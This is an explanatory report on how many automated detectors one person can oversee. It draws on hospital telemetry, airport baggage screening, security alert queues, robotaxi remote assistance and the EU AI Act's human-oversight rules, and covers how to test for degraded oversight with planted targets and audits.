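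The first part of the score also needs care, because a low rate of emergency calls may reflect a capable ward as well as a safe patient. Cantillon and colleagues examined 72,199 monitoring orders and found that the emergency team came to 3.7% of the patients. The share was 6.9% among patients with blood clots in the legs or lungs and 1.3% among those recovering from heart surgery. Cantillon and colleagues point out that some heart patients stay on specialised wards, where the nurses can deal with problems that would make nurses elsewhere call the team. A hospital that used these rates for heart patients on an ordinary ward could therefore rank their risk too low.

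### What happens if the watcher is late

Two watchers at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore also had up to 48 patients each, though the average was about 33. Software flagged abnormal heart rhythms and loose leads, and the watchers could dismiss an alert or contact the nurse. They had 15 seconds to act on a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 for an extremely fast or slow heartbeat and 60 for a loose lead or weak battery. If they did nothing in that time, the system texted the nurse, and then more senior nurses if the first didn't respond.

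Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses’ Exposure to Alarms*, analysed two months of records containing 20,775 alerts, or 341 a day. The watchers dismissed 87% of them. If each alert took 30 seconds, the two watchers would have spent about 6% of their time on alerts. By the utilisation formula, they could have handled far more patients, but the formula doesn't include the 15-second deadline, which a watcher can miss by being on the phone when an alert arrives.

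In this system, if a watcher is too slow, a nurse gets an unnecessary alarm, but the alert isn't lost. The hospital can therefore accept a higher load than one where an unanswered alert stays on the screen. The system protects less well against a watcher who wrongly dismisses an alert. Palchaudhuri and colleagues infer from the dismissals that most alerts needed no action, but this assumes the watchers were right.

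Their other data can't show how many lethal rhythms the watchers would have caught, because no monitored patient had a confirmed one. The software raised 6,954 alerts for suspected lethal rhythms, and none led to a call for the resuscitation team. The team was called seven times in those two months, but five of the patients weren't on heart monitors, and the other two had low oxygen, which a different sensor detected. These records help to explain why a watcher might stop expecting a lethal rhythm.

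A correct judgement is also of little use if the patient's nurse doesn't hear about it. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) describes the death of a 78-year-old woman in a hospital where the technicians watching the heart monitors worked in another part of the building. A technician saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward, which put him on hold because her nurse was busy with another patient. He watched the heartbeat slow further and then stop. When he called again nobody answered, and he wondered whether the staff were already with her or the trace was wrong. The nurse found her without a pulse during a routine check, and the team could not revive her.

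Giving this technician fewer patients would not have helped, because he noticed the problem in time. Cleveland Clinic tries to prevent such failures with an up-to-date list of each patient's nurse, direct mobile numbers, and a separate phone for emergencies. If a nurse doesn't answer, the call goes to the charge nurse and then to the nurse manager. Sandau and Funk note that nobody knows how often remote monitoring harms patients, and that the main American hospital accreditor was not collecting data on telemetry errors in 2018.

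Simulations in working hospitals give some idea of which arrangements are faster, but they disagree on whether staff respond sooner when watchers have a more direct way to reach nurses. Segall, Franklin and Wright (2018), in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems*, staged unannounced cardiac arrests in two hospitals and found that staff responded sooner in the one with the more direct route. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, used two wards in each of three hospitals and found that responses were faster when an intermediary passed on the message.

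An intermediary adds a step, but may be easier to reach than a nurse who is treating a patient. That would fit another result from 2022, that responses were slower when nurses felt busier. Responses were also faster when the watchers sat on the same ward, while experience made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few hospitals, any of these comparisons may reflect other differences between the hospitals. Still, a hospital that gives its watchers more patients should check whether the nurses can take the extra calls.

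### Three screeners for five lanes

At a conventional checkpoint, each X-ray machine has its own screener. Some airports instead send the images from all lanes to a shared pool of screeners, and each image goes to the next one who is free. The screeners may sit at the checkpoint or in a quiet room elsewhere. CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, gave two examples in 2017. An airport that wants to move as many passengers as possible might use five screeners for three machines, while one that wants to save staff might use three screeners for five machines.

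In both cases, a screener judges one image at a time, just as before. Pooling helps because lanes are busy at different moments. A family unpacking three laptops leaves one screener with nothing to do while bags pile up in the next lane. Suppose each of five lanes produces 120 images an hour, at irregular intervals, and an image takes 15 seconds on average. Queueing theory then gives:

| Arrangement | Images per screener per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait per image |
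|---|---|---|---|
| Five screeners, one per lane | 120 | 50% | 15 s |
| Four screeners, pooled | 150 | 63% | 3 s |
| Three screeners, pooled | 200 | 83% | 21 s |

Four pooled screeners are cheaper and faster than five separate ones. With three pooled screeners, each does two-thirds more work than one at a separate lane, and the average wait rises by only six seconds.

British airports had plenty of idle screening time to recover. *UK Perspectives on Checkpoint Screening* (Jones, 2016), a transport department presentation, reported about 15 million images a month from about 450 cabin baggage machines. That is roughly 1,100 images per machine per day, or less than five hours of viewing at 15 seconds each. Airports close lanes at quiet times, so they didn't pay screeners for all the remaining hours, but open lanes must often have been idle too. Five British airports were already pooling images,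 without any specific regulation, and the department was still asking whether pooling affected security.

The best evidence on remote screening comes from *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), which analysed two years of projected threat images at a European airport. The 1,482 screeners worked both at the lanes and in a remote room. All the images went through the same central system, so the study compares the two locations but doesn't test the effect of pooling. Screeners missed about 13% of the threats at the lanes. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, so they missed roughly one fewer threat there for every eleven or twelve missed at the lanes.

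The remote room was much quieter, and there were no impatient passengers. But screeners there may have been readier to call a bag suspicious, since they didn't see the queue that a search would create. In that case we would expect faster hits and slower decisions to clear a bag, and Latscha and colleagues found both. Remote screeners took about 0.6 seconds longer over images in which they missed a threat. The airport's system didn't record false alarms, so the researchers couldn't check this explanation directly, but early pilot studies summarised by CASRA found that remote screeners rejected slightly more bags. Part of the improvement may therefore have required extra searches.

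Pooling the queue gives screeners a heavier load. Latscha and colleagues found that hit rates fell as screeners handled more images per minute and as a session went on, and that the two effects reinforced each other, but both were small. In their model, the hit rate is about one percentage point lower under a heavy load late in a session than under a light load early in one, with each of these set one standard deviation from the average. Differences between screeners were far larger. A screener one standard deviation better than average would find about 92% of the projected threats, and one a standard deviation worse than average would find about 80%.

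An airport could therefore gain more by selecting and training screeners well than by adjusting their load within this range. Extending the result to much heavier loads would be risky, because the researchers averaged load over the whole day, which hides short rushes, and sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. European rules set this 20-minute limit for cabin baggage, although CASRA (2023) says its basis is unclear. CASRA's researchers tested longer sessions for four months with about 50 screeners at a remote checkpoint. According to Latscha and colleagues, detection in that study also declined with time, and faster when the load was high.

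Adding automated explosives detection doesn't necessarily let screeners work faster, because they may not trust it. In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli and Merks report on professional screeners who worked with simulated detectors of different quality. When the detector flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alerts were true, the screeners ignored about half of the true alerts for bombs that were hard to see. The problem could be worse in a real lane, where threats are rarer and so an even smaller share of alerts would be true. Huegli and Merks recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alerts are true.

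Pooled screening shares one safeguard with the Baltimore hospital. If a screener doesn't finish an image in time, the bag goes to the recheck station, not the passenger. An overloaded pool therefore causes more searches and longer queues, which managers will notice. But if screeners avoid timeouts by clearing bags too quickly, searches and queues don't increase, so managers may not notice the overload.

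### Analysts who share a queue of alerts

Centres that protect computer networks are organised more like a pooled checkpoint than a hospital ward. Software examines the whole network and puts its alerts in a shared queue, rather than giving each analyst a separate feed. An analyst then decides whether each alert is an attack, a mistake or something harmless.

Much of what companies say about the number of alerts comes from firms that sell tools to reduce it. For an independent study, *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres and interviewed 21. The participants confirmed that most alerts were false and that they had to check them by hand. But in many of these "false" alerts, the software had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, and the cause was legitimate, such as an administrator running a tool that an attacker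 might also use.

A more sensitive detector wouldn't remove these alerts, just as it wouldn't remove valid hospital alarms that require no action. The software would need information about what is normal in that organisation, much as Cleveland's score takes account of why a patient is on a monitor. The study relied on what analysts said about their alerts, so it didn't measure how many attacks they missed or how many alerts one analyst can handle.

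AI assistants might shorten each investigation. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical details, such as what a command does, or to help with their writing, and made the decisions themselves. They averaged about seven questions each per month, too few to change staffing much. The researchers didn't measure how many attacks were caught or missed, so the results don't show whether the model let anyone supervise more detectors.

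### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. The detector, made by Omnilert, examines images from school cameras and sends those that may show guns to people for review. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.

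The principal had also received the alert but missed the cancellation. The principal reported a possible weapon to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student before finding that he was unarmed.

The district's superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to check. The reviewers checked the alert and correctly dismissed it. The mistake came afterwards, because the principal, who could call the police, had the alert but not the result of the review. The telemetry case was a similar failure of communication, in which a correct warning did not reach the nurse.

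The district could prevent this by sending alerts only to the reviewers until they have confirmed them. But if the gun were real, the review would delay the warning, and a busy reviewer might take minutes. Alternatively, everyone could get the alert at once, clearly labelled as unconfirmed, and the police could check with the reviewers before sending officers. Either way, the number of cameras per reviewer would affect how long people had to act on an unconfirmed alert. A single incident can't show how often the detector is wrong, or how many real guns it would find.

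### Cars that ask for help

Companies that run driverless taxis report some of the highest ratios of machines to people. Waymo told an American senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond to requests for help from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A request might be about whether a lane is closed, and the car still does the driving while the assistant answers.

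Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023. Its chief executive at the time said the cars got remote help 2–4% of the time. At 3%, twenty cars would take up 60% of an assistant's time, so the ratio is about what the fan-out and utilisation formulas give.

These formulas work better for cars than for most detectors because a car, unlike an intruder or a failing heart, can usually wait. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, analysed an operator with three vehicles that needed help at every roundabout. If the vehicles had to keep moving, someone had to space them so that no two reached a roundabout together, and the best spacing was very hard to compute when their routes differed. If other traffic could push them closer together, the operator could safely send only one at a time. But if a vehicle could pull over until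 the operator was free, the problem largely disappeared.

There is also a limit to how long driverless cars can wait for an answer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant. The company said that a surge of requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers contributed to congestion. A ratio of cars to assistants based on an average day was too high when one cause affected a large part of the fleet.

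Waymo's ratio is weak evidence that one guard can supervise 43 cameras. The cars send a request for help only when their software detects low confidence. A car or gun detector that is wrong with high confidence sends no request, so the number of requests doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

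## How can an organisation tell that oversight has degraded?

Control-room software can easily record how many alerts an operator closes, how long each one takes and how often the operator agrees with the detector. All three figures can look good while the operator misses more targets, because none of them depends on whether a target was there. To measure misses, an organisation has to plant its own targets or re-examine cases that the software or the operator has closed.

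### Three reassuring figures

How often an operator agrees with the detector is a poor measure of oversight, because an operator who has stopped looking at the bags can score higher than a careful one. The airport detector flags 95 of the 100 threats in 10,000 bags. An operator who copies its verdict on every bag agrees with it 100% of the time and misses five threats. If smugglers switch to a weapon that the detector often fails to recognise and its hit rate falls to 75%, that operator misses 25 threats and still agrees with it 100% of the time. A careful colleague who rejects most of the false alarms agrees with it on only about 95% of bags.

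Counting closed alerts has the same flaw, since an operator can close them all by dismissing every one unseen.

Average response time can improve even as the worst delays grow. Suppose an operator used to answer every alert in 20 seconds. Now the operator answers 95% of them in 5 seconds, while the other 5% arrive during busy periods and wait four minutes. The average has fallen to about 17 seconds, but a four-minute wait is far too long if the alert is for a cardiac arrest.

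### A test with more and more feeds

An organisation can look for its own limit by giving the same operators several loads, such as 5, 10, 15 and 20 feeds, and planting known cases in each. Different operators should get the loads in a different order, so that practice and fatigue don't coincide with load. They should also keep their usual duties and work sessions of the usual length. The planted cases need to include:

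- targets that the detector flags
- targets on which it stays silent
- harmless cases that it flags
- targets where it flags the wrong part of the image

If a test includes only targets that the detector flags, an operator who obeys every alert will get a perfect score. Where operators see only alerts, they never see the targets that the detector misses. The organisation then has to put test targets into the feed before the detector processes it, and the result measures the combined performance of the operator and the detector.

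These invented results show what to look for:

| Feeds | Flagged targets found | Unflagged targets found | False alerts accepted | Median response | Slowest 5% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 4% | 12 s | over 40 s |
| 10 | 96% | 62% | 5% | 13 s | over 75 s |
| 15 | 94% | 41% | 9% | 13 s | over 3 min |
| 20 | 85% | 22% | 16% | 11 s | over 7 min |

The median response time hardly changes as feeds are added, and it is shortest at 20 feeds, perhaps because operators no longer check much. The share of flagged targets found stays steady up to 15 feeds. But operators find a third fewer of the unflagged targets with 15 feeds than with 10, and the slowest responses take more than twice as long. An organisation that needs 95% of its answers within 90 seconds should give each operator no more than 10 feeds. It should choose that criterion before the test, because afterwards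 it will be tempted to pick a measure that allows 15.

Running the test with both binary and graded alerts would show whether graded alerts raise the limit. At least one session should include a surge of false alarms on every feed, because a limit measured on quiet days may be too high during a surge.

### How many planted targets are enough?

Suppose an operator finds all 60 of 60 planted targets. Someone with a true miss rate of 5% would do that well about 4.6% of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. A perfect score therefore still allows a true miss rate of about 5% at 95% confidence. In general, after *n* targets without a miss, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*:

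| Miss rate to rule out | Targets needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss in 60 raises the upper limit to nearly 8%.

Comparing loads takes more targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%, an organisation needs about 200 targets at each load, or 800 for four loads. The telemetry trial had about eight cardiac arrests per load. Twenty operators could share the 800 targets, at 40 each, but the result would describe the group, so one operator who misses a third of the targets could go unnoticed among 19 good ones. The arithmetic also assumes that the targets are varied and typical, because 60 pictures of the same knife would reveal little about how well people find bombs.

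The test also needs many error-free cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider reviewers who catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the error-free cases. A test with 100 cases of each kind would measure their *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, so at the same false-alarm rate, their true hit rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Using 400 error-free cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the error-free cases.

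### Projected weapons at airports

Threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the images of real bags, is a permanent test of this kind. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. If it wasn't, a colleague inspects the bag. European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

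In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. At first, about 100 per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. That may be enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 80% where a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 80% took between 159 and 324 projections per screener, depending on the half-year, and the average screener saw 345 in six months.

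The number needed rose over the four years because average scores rose, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport's library had about 1,000 images for each type of machine, showing each weapon from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, so a rising score is weak evidence that oversight has improved.

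Screeners who did better on projected items also did better at finding real ones in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected items. The airport's quality-control team set the rules for choosing and hiding the real items. Attackers might choose differently, so their success rate could differ.

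Some projections look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed images from a large European airport to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

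Easy bags distort the score far more. The system often projects a weapon onto a nearly empty bag or a few loose items in a tray, where it is easy to see. A terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

Projection also can't expose a screener who flags every bag. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who did so would have scored 100%. Another danger is that screeners who rarely see real threats may assume a suspicious bag is safe once the system shows that it projected nothing.

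Finally, planted targets make targets seem more common. The airport aimed to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags. With one real gun in 300,000 items, a screener would see nearly 9,000 projections for each gun. The higher rate helps to counter the low-prevalence effect, and the score is fair as long as the projections continue, because screeners see targets at that rate while they work. The score doesn't apply to a guard who never sees a planted intruder.

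A load test can easily make targets too common. The ten feeds in the staffing example contain about 16 real targets in an eight-hour shift. Planting 60 more in one shift would make targets almost five times as common, and operators would probably find a larger share of them than usual. Spreading the same 60 over ten shifts would increase the number of targets per shift by less than 40%.

### Auditing closed cases

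Planted targets test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A random audit of closed cases can find others, but even a large audit may leave much uncertainty about how many targets are missed. Suppose software closes 100,000 cases a month, and an auditor checks 3,000 of them and finds no targets. As many as 1 in 1,000 closed cases, or 100 a month, could still be targets. If the operators find 100 targets a month, the audit can't rule out that they and the software together miss half of all targets.

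Auditors can find mistakes much faster by checking alerts that the operator dismissed than by checking times when the detector was silent. In the staffing example, the detector is wrongly silent about one time in 20,000. If the operator dismisses one true alert in ten, about one dismissed alert in 210 is a real target. An auditor could find several of these mistakes in a week, and they are the kind most likely to increase when the operator has too many feeds. The Baltimore hospital whose watchers dismissed 87% of alerts could have audited those dismissals to test whether they were right.

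An auditor can also check a larger share of some groups of cases than of others, provided the estimate accounts for the difference. If the auditor checks 10% of the cases just below the detector's threshold and 1% of the rest, each target found in the first group represents about ten, and each one found in the second represents about 100. Finding two targets in the first group and one in the second would suggest roughly 120 missed targets, but 100 of those would be inferred from a single case.

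Auditors miss targets too, especially after hundreds of harmless images. They should work without seeing the detector's score or the operator's decision, and the organisation should plant some targets in the audit to measure what share the auditors find. At an airport, opening some of the cleared bags would also help, because checking the X-ray again won't reveal a bomb that doesn't show up on it.

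### Can the operators manage without the detector?

An operator can do well for years with a good detector and be of little use when it fails. Gan and Gan analyse this problem for reviewers who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In their model, evidence from independent sources adds up in units of *d′* squared:

*d′*² = basic evidence + trained skill + automated checker

In one of the paper's examples, *d′*² is 0.25 + 2.46 + 6.25 = 8.96, so *d′* is about 3 and the reviewers catch 91% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. Without the checker, which contributes the 6.25, *d′*² falls to 2.71 and the reviewers catch 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

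The sum is the same ideal that people in the dot experiments failed to reach. Someone with a *d′* of 2 and a detector with a *d′* of 3 should together have a *d′*² of 13. The participants reached about 7.3, so the detector added roughly 3 instead of 9. An organisation can make this comparison by testing its operators alone, the detector alone and both together on the same cases. A shortfall means that the operators and the detector tend to miss the same cases or that the operators don't use all the detector's evidence, though a binary alarm also causes some of the shortfall because it doesn't show the score. Repeating the detector's test on new cases can reveal that the software has become worse.

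A better checker usually makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, because each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before. Gan and Gan prove that this always holds in their model if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. The proof depends on the sign of

*d′*² − *a* × *d′* + 1

where *a* is the threshold, in standard deviations, that gives the permitted false-alarm rate. The expression is positive for every *d′* if *a* is below 2, which corresponds to 2.3%. With a stricter limit of 1%, *a* is 2.33 and the expression is negative for *d′* between 0.57 and 1.76. In that range, people and checker together catch only 4% to 28% of errors, and each makes the other more useful. So under a strict limit, skill is sure to lose value only if the checker is already good. It is enough that the checker catches at least half of the errors without any trained skill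 to help it.

It follows that an organisation trying to keep its total costs low will put less into training when it gets a better checker, even if it foresees the loss of skill. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations:

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
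| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Letting skill decline isn't necessarily a mistake. Over a long simulated history that included failures, the organisation with the strongest checker missed 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But an attacker who could choose when to act would wait for a failure.

Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first cases. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout the wait, it has to start with a level of 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37. It needs less if trained people are already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the failure maintains existing skills.

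The reserve needs staff time as well as skill. If the detectors on the ten feeds in the staffing example fail, people have to check 2,000 items an hour. At 15 seconds each and 70% utilisation, that takes 12 people instead of one. Few organisations will keep eleven trained people idle, so most would have to stop some feeds, slow them down or use a second detector. Gan and Gan add that accepting more false alarms helps. In their simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets the organisation with the strongest checker catch 51% of errors when that checker fails, up from 21.5%.

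The reserve formula and the conditions under which skill loses value are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. The assumptions behind the conditions include independent evidence and normal curves of equal spread. The percentages in the table come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The evidence that real people lose skill is observational. Gan and Gan cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics had introduced AI for other examinations. The doctors may have lost skill, but different patients or less effort could also explain the fall.

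Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A similar rule could require screeners to check a minimum number of images without the detector and take a regular test.

### What European law requires

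The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

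Making operators aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias. Article 14 doesn't require organisations to measure how many targets their operators miss.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A model already on the market before the relevant date can generally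 stay on sale without meeting the new requirements if its design doesn't change significantly.

Aviation security law, rather than the Act itself, will probably set the rules for airport screening equipment. The Act mostly leaves the rules for this and some other sectors to the sectors' own laws, which are to adopt matching requirements later.

The Act sets no maximum number of detectors per person. Its only numerical rule for oversight requires at least two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remain free to organise their own staff. The closest sector limits are in European aviation rules, which restrict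 a cabin screener's session to 20 minutes, and process-plant standards, which limit alarms, not detectors, per operator. An organisation that gave one person 100 detectors would break no numerical limit in the Act, but it might struggle to show that this person could "duly monitor" them all.
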